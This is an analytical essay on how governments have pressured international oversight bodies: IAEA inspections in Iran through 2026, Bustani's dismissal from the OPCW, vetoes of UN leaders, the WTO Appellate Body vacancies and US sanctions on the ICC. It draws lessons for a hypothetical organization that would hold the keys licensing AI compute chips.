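The 2023 decision was within Iran's formal rights. Inspectors need the approval of a state under safeguards to work on its territory, and the state can withdraw its approval of any of them. The agency can send replacements, but they take time to learn how a complicated enrichment plant works, so a state can weaken the inspectorate this way even if it allows every inspection.

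### The June 2025 finding and the strikes

On 31 May 2025, Grossi sent the Board a full assessment of the undeclared sites. He concluded that three of the four had belonged to a structured nuclear programme that Iran had hidden until the early 2000s. The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Report on Iran Is Cause for Concern* described this as clear evidence of past violations, but noted that the agency had found no evidence of a current illicit programme.

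The Board found Iran in non-compliance on 12 June by 19 votes to 3, with 11 abstentions. China, Russia and Burkina Faso voted against, according to SpaceWar's *UN nuclear watchdog slams Iran's 'non-compliance'* (2025). The Board also found that the agency could not verify that Iran had not diverted nuclear material. This second finding meant that the agency lacked information, not that Iran was building a bomb.

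Israel attacked the next day. The United States joined on 22 June, and the fighting lasted until 24 June. Grossi reported in the IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025) that the strikes affected seven facilities known to have contained nuclear material. On the first day of the attacks, Iran's foreign minister wrote to Grossi that Iran would take "special measures" to protect its nuclear materials. Grossi replied that Iran had to declare any transfer. The agency has not received an accounting report since.

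Israel must have begun planning its 12-day campaign before the Board's vote, but the vote gave governments that supported the strikes an official finding to cite. *Compliance Conundrums and the Credibility of the IAEA* (Alvira, 2026) describes the finding as the apparent start of a serious escalation that culminated in the strikes, after which Iran accused Grossi of partiality.

### Iran's charge against the agency

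Iranian officials said that Grossi's report had given Israel a pretext, and some accused the agency of passing information to the attackers. Grossi answered in interviews that the report contained little new information and that his inspectors had no proof of a systematic effort to build a nuclear weapon.

One incident made the accusation easier to believe. On 14 May 2025, two inspectors left the enrichment plant at Fordow with pages that partly described its interior, and took them to Vienna instead of leaving them in the agency's office at the plant. The agency returned the pages on 26 May and expressed regret for the mistake. Less than a month later, the United States and Israel attacked Fordow. In August, Iran withdrew its approval of both inspectors. The IAEA called this unjustified, saying that the pages contained nothing that compromised the plant's security and that the inspectors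 had not breached confidentiality. There is no public evidence that the pages helped anyone plan an attack, but Iranian officials could not check whether they had, just as a developer could not check who had read the workload descriptions it sent to a keyholder.

Iran also complained that the agency had not condemned the strikes. Grossi had told the Board on 13 June that nobody should ever attack a nuclear facility, and had cited resolutions that called such attacks a violation of the UN Charter. But he had not condemned Israel or the United States for breaking that rule. His office requires this kind of neutrality, but Iran's government probably saw it as taking sides.

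Ali Larijani, an adviser to Iran's Supreme Leader, wrote that Iran would settle accounts with Grossi after the war, and the hardline newspaper *Kayhan* called for Grossi's execution as an Israeli spy. Iran's ambassador to the UN denied that Grossi was in danger, but Austria assigned Grossi guards from its Cobra police unit. The IAEA confirmed the protection but said it could not confirm where the specific threat had come from.

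### A law, an arrangement and a cancellation

By the end of June 2025, the agency had withdrawn all its inspectors from Iran for their safety. On 2 July, Iran enacted a law that suspended cooperation with the agency until Iran's Supreme National Security Council decided that certain conditions had been met. Xinhua's *Iran slams IAEA board resolution referring nuclear issue to UN Security Council* (2026) attributes the law to safety concerns and the agency's failure to condemn the strikes.

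In August, Iran proposed new rules. The agency would request inspections of undamaged sites case by case. Iran would report on the damaged sites within a month, and the two sides would then negotiate access. Grossi replied that Iran could not suspend its safeguards agreement under any circumstances. He offered to discuss how inspections could take account of Iran's security concerns, but he also wanted special reports on its enriched uranium.

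With Egypt's help, Iran and the IAEA agreed in Cairo that September on a way to resume inspections. Experts would review the approach to each facility, but Iran's legal obligations would stay the same (World Nuclear News' *Iran, IAEA agree to resume cooperation*). UN sanctions on Iran returned the same month through a procedure called snapback, which strained the agreement almost at once. Even so, inspectors returned to many of the undamaged sites.

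On 20 November, the Board passed a resolution from the United States, France, Germany and the United Kingdom that urged Iran to account for its uranium. *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran* (Davenport, 2025) reports that Iran then formally cancelled the Cairo arrangement. The Board was entitled to ask where the uranium was, and the staff had been asking the same thing for months. But the staff had negotiated the arrangement as a compromise, and their own board's vote gave Iran a reason to end it.

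The cancellation had limited practical effect. Iran continued to let inspectors into undamaged sites through the winter and keep them out of damaged ones, as it had under the arrangement.

### The war of 2026 and the lost uranium

In February 2026, Grossi attended indirect talks between the United States and Iran in Geneva and advised on how inspectors could verify a deal. On 28 February, the United States and Israel attacked Iran again and killed its Supreme Leader, Ali Khamenei. The agency stopped all inspections in the country. Two days later, Grossi told the Board that he shared its "deep sense of frustration" over the failure of diplomacy (IAEA, 2026).

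Inspectors returned briefly in early June, to the Bushehr nuclear power plant. By then the agency had lost what it calls continuity of knowledge. Inspectors normally combine visits, seals and cameras to confirm that the material they last counted is still there, and agency practice is to verify highly enriched uranium every month. After a gap in that record, they have to find and measure everything again, and may never establish what happened in between.

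Later in June, the United States and Iran signed a 14-point memorandum on ending the war, and Grossi expected inspections to go ahead (Deccan Chronicle's *UN Watchdog to Resume Iran Nuclear Inspections* (2026)). He said the deal granted inspectors access, but Iran's deputy foreign minister said there were no plans to grant any (The Express Tribune's *Iran deal grants access to nuclear inspectors, IAEA chief says* (2026)). The inspectors did not get into the bombed sites, and by September the two countries were exchanging strikes again.

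On 9 September, almost 15 months after finding Iran in non-compliance, the Board reported the country to the Security Council for the first time in 20 years. One member could not vote because it had not paid its dues, according to ABC News' *UN nuclear watchdog board reports Iran to the UN Security Council* (2026).

| Date | Board decision | For | Against | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 February 2006 | Report Iran to the Security Council | 27 | 3 | 5 |
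| 12 June 2025 | Find Iran in non-compliance | 19 | 3 | 11 |
| 10 June 2026 | Demand information and access | 21 | 3 | 10 |
| 9 September 2026 | Report Iran to the Security Council | 23 | 3 | 8 |

Three states voted against each referral, but in 2026 two of them were Russia and China, which can veto Security Council resolutions. The Council discussed Iran on 27 October, and Grossi again asked for access. Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026) describes the referral as largely symbolic because Russia and China could block any sanctions. If a keyholder's board decided by majority, the same 23 votes could stop a country's chips even if Russia and China objected.

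When the Board met in the week of 16 November, Grossi reported that the only site inspectors had visited in the previous quarter was Bushehr, in mid-September. He was also increasingly worried about an enrichment plant at Isfahan that inspectors had never seen. Iran had told the agency about the plant in June 2025, and inspectors were due to visit it on the day Israel attacked. The agency still does not know exactly where the plant is or whether it contains nuclear material, according to Newsday's *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026).

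### Who is to blame for the deadlock

Iran argues that the attacks caused the problem. Najafi argued that the damaged sites were probably contaminated and that technicians could not safely work there while the United States threatened to bomb the sites again. Iran also says that anything inspectors learn will reach Washington, because the United States sits on the Board. In November 2026, Iran pointed to an American offer of up to $20 million for information about its nuclear programme. Iran says it will resume full safeguards when conditions permit, and its president told Fox News in September that it would accept verification as part of a wider diplomatic agreement (Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026)).

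The four Western governments accuse Iran of "stonewalling". In a joint statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*, they cited Grossi's view that no current technical problem prevents inspectors from visiting the bombed sites. Iran's earlier record also supports their accusation, because the failures behind the June 2025 finding went back to 2019 and the strikes cannot explain them.

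The agency agrees with parts of both arguments. It accepts that the attacks created an unprecedented situation and has suggested "technical and gradual measures" that could lead back to normal inspections. But it insists that the safeguards agreement remains in force and that it cannot rule out diversion without information and access.

Iran could tell the agency where the uranium is without letting anyone visit. Its foreign minister said in March that the material lay under rubble and that Iran had no plan to recover it. A precise declaration would fulfil an important legal duty, but it could also give the United States a list of targets. It is reasonable for Iran to fear another attack, and also reasonable to suspect that it might be using that fear as an excuse to hide material. Inspectors cannot tell which explanation is right without the access that Iran is refusing.

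### What a host could do to a keyholder

North Korea expelled IAEA inspectors in 2002. Iran did not need to, because the agency pulled its own staff out of a war zone. Iran then chose which sites they could return to. A host country can therefore keep a custodian out by expelling its staff, or by refusing to let them back in after someone else has driven them out.

A keyholder that issued expiring licences and kept its keys abroad would be in a stronger position than the IAEA, because a host that expelled all of the keyholder's staff would still need its signature to renew the licences.

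The keyholder would then have to decide without seeing anything. If licences lasted a month, the same as the agency's interval for checking highly enriched uranium, and the host had shut out the keyholder's inspectors on 13 June 2025, then by the November 2026 Board meeting the keyholder would have had to decide 17 times whether to renew. Signing each time would have meant approving workloads that it could not check, while refusing each time would have cut off AI compute for 17 months in a country that others had already bombed. Under either policy, one side would have accused the keyholder of being captured.

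States should also not choose the individuals who judge them. If a keyholder's treaty copied the IAEA rule that lets states reject inspectors, a government could keep rejecting signers until only inexperienced or friendly ones remained. The United States and China might still demand this right, since each would worry about officers from the other country.

### When others act on a neutral finding

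The United States invaded Iraq in 2003 even though the agency had reported no evidence of a revived weapons programme there. In 2025, the agency reported no proof of a systematic effort to build a weapon in Iran, and Israel still attacked. Governments that have decided to use force seem to find it easy to ignore such reports when they are inconvenient, and useful to cite them when they contain something damaging.

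A state could use a keyholder's refusal in the same way, and a refusal would be easier to quote than a long technical report. Under the treaty drafted by Scher and colleagues, a state might cite the refusal to justify bombing data centres. A government looking for a pretext would have reason to press the keyholder to refuse. An officer who thought a refusal would start a war might sign a dangerous licence to prevent it. The keyholder could try to reduce the risk by separating "we cannot verify this" from "we have found a violation", but Grossi and the Board both made a similar distinction in 2025, and it did not protect Iran.

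The information a keyholder collects would also be dangerous. Under the same treaty's sharing rule, the American and Chinese governments would presumably learn the locations and workloads of each other's largest clusters. A keyholder's staff could instead withhold those details from the governing board in ordinary times. But the board would need to see them to judge an alleged violation, which is when an attack would be most likely.

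## Agency heads removed, refused or left unappointed

A government that dislikes an international official's decisions can try to replace the official. Dismissing the head of an organization mid-term takes the votes of many other states. Denying the official a second term or keeping a post empty can be much easier, because some organizations let a single state block an appointment.

| Official or body | What the opposing government did | What it needed | Outcome |
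|---|---|---|---|
| Trygve Lie, UN, 1950 | Soviet veto, then a boycott | Its own veto | Other states extended his term, but he resigned in 1952 |
| Boutros Boutros-Ghali, UN, 1996 | US veto of a second term | Its own veto | Left after one term |
| Robert Watson, climate panel, 2002 | US backed a rival candidate | Most of the governments voting | Lost the post |
| José Bustani, chemical weapons body, 2002 | US-led dismissal | Two-thirds of the yes and no votes | Lost the post in mid-term |
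| Mohamed ElBaradei, IAEA, 2005 | US opposed a third term | Support from other board members | Kept the post |
| Appellate Body, World Trade Organization, 2016–2019 | US blocked appointments | Its own objection | Too few judges left to hear cases |

### The dismissal of José Bustani

José Bustani, a Brazilian diplomat, was the first head of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which carries out inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention. In May 2000 its members renewed his appointment by acclamation, a year early, for a term ending in May 2005. By January 2002 the United States wanted him removed, and *Chemical Weapons Convention Chief Removed at U.S. Initiative* (Brugger 2002) describes its campaign. The United States and four allies first asked Brazil to arrange his departure quietly. When that failed, the United States asked the OPCW's Executive Council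 to pass a motion of no confidence in him, and when that also failed, it called a special session of all the member states. The session dismissed Bustani with immediate effect on 22 April 2002.

The motion failed in the Executive Council, but dismissal passed in the special session because the two bodies had different voting rules. The Council required two-thirds of all its members, or 28 of 41, and the motion got 17 votes, with five against and 18 abstentions. The special session required two-thirds of the members present and voting, which excluded abstentions. According to the OPCW's *Report of the First Special Session* (2002), 48 states voted for dismissal, seven voted against and 43 abstained, so about a third of the OPCW's 145 members were enough to pass it. The Council's motion would also have passed under the session's rule, with 77% of the yes and no votes. Under the Council's rule,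 the session would have needed 97 votes for dismissal, about twice as many as the United States got.

Financial pressure from the United States probably helped remove Bustani, though nobody knows how many votes it changed. The United States paid 22% of the OPCW's budget, and an OPCW official said that it had implicitly threatened to withhold the rest of its dues if Bustani stayed. In the OPCW's *Statement by the Director-General at the Special Session* (2002), Bustani said that the United States had paid €6 million of the €12 million it owed for the year, so the threat concerned the other €6 million. He asked the delegates whether the organization's independence was "this cheap".

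The American case against Bustani was mainly about his management, citing a deficit in 2000, unreliable financial information and disdain for the Executive Council. Some of these complaints were older than the dispute over Iraq. A minister told Parliament that the British ambassador and other major contributors had complained to Bustani in February 2001 about his cuts to the inspection programme (Hansard (2002)). Bustani blamed the cuts on chronic underfunding.

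Bustani thought the real reason for his removal was his independence, especially his attempt to bring Iraq into the Chemical Weapons Convention. Iraqi membership would have sent his inspectors there while the United States was making its case for war. John Bolton, a senior State Department official, ran the campaign against him. Avis Bohlen, one of Bolton's deputies, later told the Associated Press, in a report carried by the Sun Journal, that the idea of removing Bustani did not start with Bolton, but that the Iraq initiative made Bolton decide Bustani had to go. Bohlen had no obvious reason to help Bustani, so Iraq was probably decisive for Bolton, though other officials and governments may have cared more about the budget.

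Bustani also says Bolton threatened him in person. In The Intercept's *We Know Where Your Kids Live* (2018), he recalls Bolton giving him 24 hours to leave and mentioning his two sons in New York. Two former colleagues and his son-in-law remember him describing the remark at the time. A third colleague, who was in the room, recalls a threat to Bustani's reputation but cannot remember whether Bolton mentioned the children. In his memoir, Bolton says only that he offered Bustani a dignified exit.

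Bustani's conduct under this pressure was mixed. On 5 April he wrote to every member's foreign minister that he would give the largest contributors no special treatment. The same day, according to the American speech in the Acronym Institute's *Statements to CWC Special Session, April 21*, he privately offered to appoint an American deputy, "freely chosen by the United States", if Washington would drop the special session. Washington refused and read the offer aloud to the delegates. The only account of the offer comes from his accusers, although they quoted the document. If it is accurate, the threat of dismissal led him to offer a powerful government one of his organization's most senior posts. The head of a keyholder organization could privately offer a similar bargain, and a government that wanted influence over the keys might accept.

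### A ruling that came too late

Bustani took his case to the ILO Administrative Tribunal, which hears employment disputes for many international organizations. The OPCW argued that its head was not a staff member and that his dismissal was a political decision, which no employment tribunal could review. *Judgment No. 2232* rejected both arguments, found the dismissal unlawful and called the reasons given for it "extremely vague". The tribunal reasoned that officials would be vulnerable to political pressure if member states could end their appointments whenever they liked. It accepted that grave misconduct might justify a dismissal, but only after the official had been able to present a defence before an independent and impartial body.

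Almost 15 months after Bustani's dismissal, the tribunal awarded him his salary to the end of his term and €50,000 in moral damages. He had not asked for his job back, and his successor, Rogelio Pfirter, had already been in office for a year. A government that removed the head of a keyholder organization to obtain one signature would have had plenty of time to use that signature before such a judgment.

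The United States took a different view of the job. The day after the vote, Mahley (2002), in *Statement by Ambassador Donald A. Mahley*, compared the member states to shareholders and said that the Director-General "serves at their pleasure". That arrangement is reasonable for a company, but a keyholder would sometimes have to refuse its largest members, and it could hardly do so if they could dismiss its head for refusing.

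### Refusing another term

The UN General Assembly appoints the Secretary-General on the recommendation of the Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto a candidate. According to a chronology by the Global Policy Forum, the American secretary of state phoned the *New York Times* on 19 June 1996 to say, anonymously, that the United States would not support a second term for Boutros Boutros-Ghali. Ten of the Council's 15 members sponsored a resolution to reappoint him anyway. The resolution received 14 votes on 19 November but failed because of a single vote against, according to the UN Security Council's *Summary Statement by the Secretary-General* (1996).

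The Deseret News' *U.S. vetoes a second term for U.N. secretary general* (1996) reports that senior American officials saw replacing Boutros-Ghali as the only way to persuade Congress to pay the $1.5 billion that the United States owed the UN. He had no legal remedy like Bustani's, because nobody has to justify declining to reappoint someone.

The NYU Center on International Cooperation's *The Process for Selecting the Secretary-General of the United Nations* (2025) notes that this is the only formal veto in a Secretary-General election since the Council began using straw polls, informal secret votes held before the real one. The threat of a veto matters far more often, because straw polls reveal likely vetoes early enough for candidates to withdraw or for the Council to look for someone else.

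No country could veto the reelection of Robert Watson, chair of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which assesses climate research for governments. In February 2001 a lobbyist for the oil company ExxonMobil sent the White House a memo asking whether the United States could have Watson replaced. The United States later declined to renominate him and backed Rajendra Pachauri, an Indian engineer and economist, who defeated him on 19 April 2002, three days before Bustani's dismissal. The memo does not prove that the company caused the decision. Many developing countries also wanted a chair from the developing world, so Pachauri already had a good chance.

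The United States lacked that advantage in 2005, when it opposed a third term for Mohamed ElBaradei, who had contradicted its claims about Iraq and whom it considered too soft on Iran. American officials argued that nobody should head an international organization for more than two terms. The *Washington Post* reported in December 2004 that they had been listening to his phone calls with Iranian diplomats, looking for something to use against him. They approached Australia's foreign minister, Alexander Downer, about replacing him, but he did not run, and no other candidate came forward by the deadline.

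Washington dropped its objection in June 2005, and the IAEA's Board reappointed ElBaradei by consensus. The United States had no veto on the Board, few allies willing to oppose him and no replacement candidate. The failure to find the alleged weapons in Iraq had also made it harder to argue that his judgement was the poor one. A treaty could partly reproduce the first two of these conditions for a keyholder by giving no state a veto and requiring broad support for any change of leadership.

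### Boycotts and empty chairs

Trygve Lie, the first Secretary-General, stayed in office despite a Soviet veto, but he could not do his job properly because the Soviet Union then refused to deal with him as Secretary-General. It had vetoed his second term in October 1950, after he supported the UN's military action in Korea. The General Assembly extended his term by three years without a Security Council recommendation, by 46 votes to five with eight abstentions. According to Security Council Report's *Power, Process and Participation* (2026), his supporters argued that the Assembly was merely amending its own 1946 resolution on his term, while the Soviet Union called the move illegal.

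Lie announced his resignation in November 1952 but stayed until Dag Hammarskjöld took over the following April. In those months he allowed FBI officers into UN headquarters to investigate and fingerprint its American staff. The Global Observatory's *Avoiding Deadlock in the Selection of a New UN Secretary-General* (2026) suggests the long handover may have weakened the office. The Soviet boycott may also have made Lie more dependent on the United States, although he might have given way to Washington even without it.

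A state that boycotted a keyholder would lose more than the Soviet Union did, because it would still need licences for its chips.

A government can disable an international body without dismissing anyone, as the United States did with the Appellate Body of the World Trade Organization (WTO). The body had seven judges, three of whom heard each appeal. They served four-year terms, renewable once, and every appointment needed the agreement of all WTO members. The United States complained that the judges exceeded their powers and missed their deadlines. In 2016 it blocked the reappointment of a South Korean judge, Seung Wha Chang, because it disagreed with rulings he had taken part in. From 2017 it blocked all new appointments. When two more terms ended on 10 December 2019, only one judge was left, too few to hear an appeal.

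A government that lost a trade case could then keep the ruling from taking effect by appealing to a body that was unable to meet. Other WTO members could see the shortage coming for more than two years, and almost all wanted to fill the posts, but they could not do so under the consensus rule.

A panel of key-holding officers could lose its members in the same way. In the first section's 3-of-5 example, each officer had a 20% chance of refusing a legitimate request, and the panel had about a 6% chance of wrongly refusing it. If one post is vacant and the rule still requires three signatures, the panel's chance rises to 18%. With two vacancies it is 49%. With three the panel cannot approve anything, so a state could stop its rivals' chips by repeatedly objecting to nominees.

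### The race for UN Secretary-General in 2026

The UN may soon have a vacancy at the top. António Guterres's term ends on 31 December 2026, and by 4 December the Security Council had not agreed on a successor. After the ninth straw poll, on 20 November, the American ambassador urged candidates without enough support to step aside, as Massoud (2026), in *UN Security Council's ninth straw poll brings no resolution*, reports. The tenth, on 30 November, did not settle the matter either. ABC News' *UN still hasn't agreed on its next secretary-general* (2026) gives these results for four of the eight candidates:

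| Candidate | Encourage | Discourage | Permanent members discouraging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rebeca Grynspan, Costa Rica | 11 | 4 | 2 |
| Lana Nusseibeh, United Arab Emirates | 8 | 5 | 1 |
| Carolyn Rodrigues Birkett, Guyana | 8 | 5 | 2 |
| Rafael Grossi, Argentina | 7 | 8 | 3 |

A candidate for UN secretary-general needs nine votes in the Security Council and no veto. Grynspan had enough votes, but every candidate still faced opposition from at least one permanent member. Objections can be unrelated to the job. A group of Republican lawmakers asked the Trump administration to veto Grynspan because of her alleged views on abortion, according to AsiaOne's *UN still hasn't agreed on its next secretary-general* (2026).

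The UN Charter has no procedure for a vacancy in the post of Secretary-General. The Straits Times' *UN could soon be leaderless as race to succeed Guterres stalls* (2026) reports that officials were considering a temporary extension for Guterres or an acting chief. A former UN official told the paper that most work would continue but that nobody could make senior appointments or handle the budget. The closest precedent is from 1961, when Hammarskjöld died in a plane crash. His assistant, Andrew Cordier, informally ran the UN for nearly seven weeks, but he had no authority to change the size or strategy of its operation in the Congo. If a keyholder's licences lasted a few days and only its head could sign them, a seven-week gap would stop every chip.

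Richard Gowan of the International Crisis Group, a think tank, considers the UN's appointment process, with its vetoes, irrational, but says it may be needed to produce a leader the major powers will listen to. A keyholder would also need the major powers' cooperation, at least until they could no longer obtain unlocked chips.

### The cost of wanting another job

Grossi is running for Secretary-General while still heading the IAEA. The letter that opened the race suggested that candidates from the UN system suspend their work to avoid conflicts of interest and unfair advantages. Grossi held a press conference as head of the IAEA on 18 November. Two days later, *A New Twist in the Race for UN Secretary-General* (Goldberg, 2026) still counted him among the three real contenders going into the ninth poll.

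Grossi's two roles conflict because any permanent member can end his candidacy, and the five disagree about how to respond to his reports on Iran. Anyone in his position has a reason to avoid writing anything that would seriously offend one of them. There is no evidence that Grossi has changed a finding. Three permanent members voted against him, but this does not prove his independence, because the ballots are secret and they may have had other reasons. Still, any government that dislikes one of his reports can now say that he wrote it to win votes.

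An ambitious official who faces five possible vetoes is often safest being vague or putting off a decision. An inspector can do that for a while without much harm, but if a keyholder delays renewing licences that expire, the developer's chips stop working.

The cases of Bustani, Boutros-Ghali and ElBaradei show what governments can do to agency heads, but they are poor evidence of how often officials quietly give in. Suppose 100 agency heads each face a decision that would anger a major power. Ninety quietly give in and ten resist, of whom four keep their jobs. Historians would find ten public fights and might conclude that officials survive 40% of the time, although only 4% both resisted and survived. The real proportions are unknown, and some of the officials who went along quietly may never have disagreed with the major power.

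### Which protections would work

The most popular remedy is a single long term. In December 2025 Ban Ki-moon, a former Secretary-General, told the Security Council that the prospect of a second term makes a Secretary-General "overly dependent" on its permanent members, and he recommended a single seven-year term. A UN working group had strongly supported a seven-year limit in the 1990s, but the subject became too controversial after the United States opposed Boutros-Ghali. Governments raised the idea again in negotiations in 2025, along with a four-year term renewable once. The permanent members apparently rejected every proposal to change the term. Security Council Report points out that candidates could promise to serve only one term, but they could break that promise.

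The treaty that creates a keyholder could limit each signer to one term. Such a limit would have prevented Washington from using reappointment as leverage against Boutros-Ghali. It would not have saved Bustani, whom governments dismissed mid-term, and it would not remove Grossi's conflict of interest, because he wants a different job. The treaty would also have to bar signers from other international posts, and from government and AI industry jobs, for several years after they leave. This ban would deter some good applicants, so the keyholder would probably have to pay signers a generous pension.

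Allowing removal only for cause would address Bustani's case if the rule applied before a dismissal took effect. The Chemical Weapons Convention had no rule on dismissing a Director-General, so the members used their ordinary voting procedure. It would be better to keep an accused officer in post until an independent panel had heard the evidence, but if the accusation were true, a captured officer might then keep a key for months. The treaty could instead suspend the officer's key share and give it to a substitute chosen in advance by lot, so that the accusers could not pick the replacement. The panel would also have to rule within weeks, since the tribunal took a year to rule on Bustani's complaint.

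Automatic continuation, under which an officer stays until a successor arrives, would prevent empty posts. But it would also give any state that likes the current officer a reason to block every successor, and the officer would then depend on that state to keep the post. The WTO had a limited version of this rule, which let judges finish appeals they had begun before their terms ended, and the rule was one of the United States' complaints. A list of substitutes, whom members appoint at the same time as the officers, would work better because a substitute could fill a vacancy without a new vote.

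Dividing the key among several officers would help most against pressure on one person. If five officers served single ten-year terms and one retired every two years, a government that controlled every appointment would need between four and six years to install the three signers it needed. Blocking every appointment would take just as long to create three vacancies. If all five terms ended on the same day, a single deadlock could leave all five seats vacant.

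Staggered terms would achieve little if the executive head could reassign the officers, or if the members could dismiss all five in one vote. Under the rule the OPCW's members used, the 48 votes that removed Bustani could also have removed four colleagues. The treaty would therefore have to protect each officer separately against dismissal, and make that protection at least as hard to amend as the rules on the keys.

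## United States sanctions on the International Criminal Court

Even an officer whom nobody can dismiss needs a bank account, an e-mail address and permission to travel, and the United States has used sanctions to take some of these away from judges and prosecutors at the International Criminal Court (ICC). The court, based in The Hague, tries people for genocide, war crimes and other grave crimes. It has 125 member states, not including the United States, China, Russia and Israel. By late November 2026, the court itself and 13 current and former members of its staff were under American sanctions, according to ABC News' *Under sanctions from Washington, the International Criminal Court holds its annual meeting* (2026). The judges have continued to issue rulings that the United States opposes, but the sanctions have delayed other work, and some member states now want to negotiate.

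### How a listing works

The US Treasury keeps a list of people and organizations under sanctions, called the Specially Designated Nationals list. If it adds a judge, American banks must freeze any of the judge's property that they hold. American citizens and companies may not pay the judge or provide them with services, which rules out both consultancy fees and credit cards. The judge cannot enter the United States, and the order behind the ICC sanctions extends this ban to close relatives. Americans who break the rules risk up to 20 years in prison, according to DAWN (2026), an advocacy group that is suing over the sanctions.

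Many firms outside the United States comply too. Baker McKenzie's *OFAC publishes regulations to implement the executive order imposing sanctions* gives two legal reasons. First, a foreign firm can be liable for causing an American one to break the rules. A Dutch bank might do this if it sent a sanctioned judge's dollars through New York. Second, a firm that gives a sanctioned person "material support" can be sanctioned itself. A European software company that rents American cloud servers faces the same risks as the bank.

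Even a small risk of losing access to dollars can lead a bank to close a listed court's accounts. Suppose the bank earns €100,000 a year from the accounts and would lose €500 million if it could no longer deal in dollars. A one-in-a-thousand chance of that loss costs the bank €500,000 on average, so it is €400,000 better off closing the accounts.

### From one prosecutor to the whole court

The first listings came in September 2020, when the first Trump administration sanctioned the court's prosecutor, Fatou Bensouda, and her colleague Phakiso Mochochoko, who were working on an investigation that included American forces in Afghanistan. The Biden administration lifted the sanctions in April 2021. On 6 February 2025, President Trump signed a new order, *Imposing Sanctions on the International Criminal Court* (White House, 2025), and the listings resumed.

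| Date | Whom the United States listed | Main reason it gave |
|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | Karim Khan, the prosecutor | Cases against Americans and Israelis |
| 5 June 2025 | Four judges | Rulings on Afghanistan and Israel |
| 20 August 2025 | Two judges and two deputy prosecutors | Work on the same cases |
| 18 December 2025 | Two judges | Voting against an Israeli appeal |
| 18 August 2026 | Tomoko Akane, the court's president, and Abdoulaye Seye, a trial lawyer | Work on cases against officials of states that reject the court's jurisdiction |
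| 9 October 2026 | The whole court | The same kind of case |

The United States also listed a UN expert and three Palestinian human rights groups. These four and the 13 court officials make up the 17 earlier listings counted in Mr. Sanctions' *October 9, 2026* (2026).

Willkie's *United States sanctions four ICC judges* (2025) reports that two of the four judges sanctioned in June 2025 had authorized the Afghanistan investigation. They did so in March 2020, more than five years earlier. A later government could likewise punish an officer for signing or refusing a compute licence, long after the officer has left the job.

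The October 2026 listing immediately froze the court's American property, but its main effects are still to come. A general licence lets American firms maintain or wind down their dealings with the court until 7 April 2027. *Regret Is Not a Defence* (Jimenez Martinez, 2026) reports that the State Department has presented these six months as time for member states to make progress on American concerns. Other licences cover pensions, some matters involving detainees, and some telecommunications and business software.

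The general licence works much like an expiring compute licence. If the US government does nothing, the licence expires and the court loses its American suppliers. The court's members therefore have to make an offer, while the US government can wait.

### The American case and the court's answer

The United States objects to the court's investigation in Afghanistan and to the arrest warrants for Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, and his former defence minister. It argues that a court created by treaty has no authority over citizens of countries that never joined. Secretary of State Marco Rubio said, "Either the ICC will end its threats, or we will end the ICC" (Lee (2026), in *US hits International Criminal Court with sweeping sanctions*).

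The court's founding treaty, the Rome Statute, covers some of these people. The court can try anyone for crimes committed on a member's territory, whatever their nationality (van den Berg (2026), in *International Criminal Court meets under cloud of US sanctions*). The United States wants the court to try only members' own nationals. The court called the October sanctions an attempt to obstruct justice, and Akane said the court would continue to act only on the law and the evidence (Quell (2026), in *‘Piece by piece’*).

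Defenders of the court's position usually argue that Afghanistan could try a foreigner for a crime committed in Kabul, so it can let an international court do the same. Many lawyers find this argument convincing, though they disagree more about applying it to sitting heads of state. A keyholder would face a similar dispute if its treaty allowed it to refuse licences for chips in countries that had not signed.

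### Cards, e-mail and software

In May 2025, court staff told the Associated Press that Microsoft had cancelled Khan's e-mail address. His British bank accounts were blocked too, and six senior officials had left the court because of concerns about sanctions. Microsoft said that it had never stopped serving the court as a whole and had been in contact with the court throughout the process that led to Khan's disconnection. It is still unclear who made the final decision to cut him off.

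Nicolas Guillou, a French judge, told *Le Monde* in November 2025 that American companies had closed his accounts. When he booked a hotel in France through Expedia, an American travel site, the company cancelled the booking within hours. Kimberly Prost, a Canadian judge, told the Associated Press that she had lost her credit cards and that e-books she had bought had vanished from her device. Both judges have an interest in drawing attention to the sanctions, but their reports are consistent with what the law requires of American companies.

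The court has tried to reduce its dependence on American suppliers. In early 2025 it paid salaries three months in advance, and that October it confirmed that it would replace Microsoft's office software with openDesk, an open-source package from a company owned by the German government. The October 2026 sanctions also threaten the court's access to dollars and American financial services. It has no comparable substitute for these, so they will probably be harder to replace than office software.

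The sanctions have done some of their clearest damage to people outside the court. The court's Trust Fund for Victims helps carry out orders to compensate victims of crimes. ABC News reports that one project to provide medical services is more than a year late because a partner organization withdrew over the sanctions. The fund's director would not name the project for fear of causing it more trouble.

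The court's members had planned to hold their 2026 assembly at UN headquarters in New York, but the sanctions and visa restrictions would have kept some participants out. They moved it to The Hague and cut it from 11 days to eight (Jimenez Martinez, 2026, *Governing Under Siege*).

### Did the rulings change?

The Israeli case is the best test of whether the judges would yield to pressure, because the United States had told them what it wanted and shown them what would happen if they refused. In July 2025, a month after the United States sanctioned the first four judges, the court rejected Israel's request to withdraw the arrest warrants. In December, a majority of appeals judges rejected another Israeli challenge. Three days later, the United States sanctioned two members of that majority.

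The court also continued with other cases. In October 2025 it convicted a Sudanese militia leader of crimes in Darfur, and in November it confirmed charges against the Ugandan rebel leader Joseph Kony in his absence. The United States had no objection to either case, so they show only that the court could still function.

The evidence about prosecutors is less reassuring. In September 2021, five months after the first sanctions ended, Khan announced that he would focus on crimes by the Taliban and Islamic State in Afghanistan and give American forces a lower priority. He cited limited resources and the scale of the two groups' crimes. Those may have been his only reasons, but a prosecutor who wanted to avoid new sanctions could have given the same ones. If the decision was a concession, it did not protect him permanently, since the United States sanctioned him in 2025.

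Judges have to publish their rulings, but prosecutors decide in private which warrants to request, so nobody outside the court can count the requests they dropped out of fear. Khan also went on leave in May 2025 during an investigation into alleged sexual misconduct, which he denies, so it is hard to separate the effect of the sanctions on his office from the effect of his absence.

A keyholder's officers would have similar private choices. An officer could keep refusing dangerous requests in public but stop asking a powerful government's developers awkward questions, and the record would show only properly signed licences.

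### Russia's criminal cases

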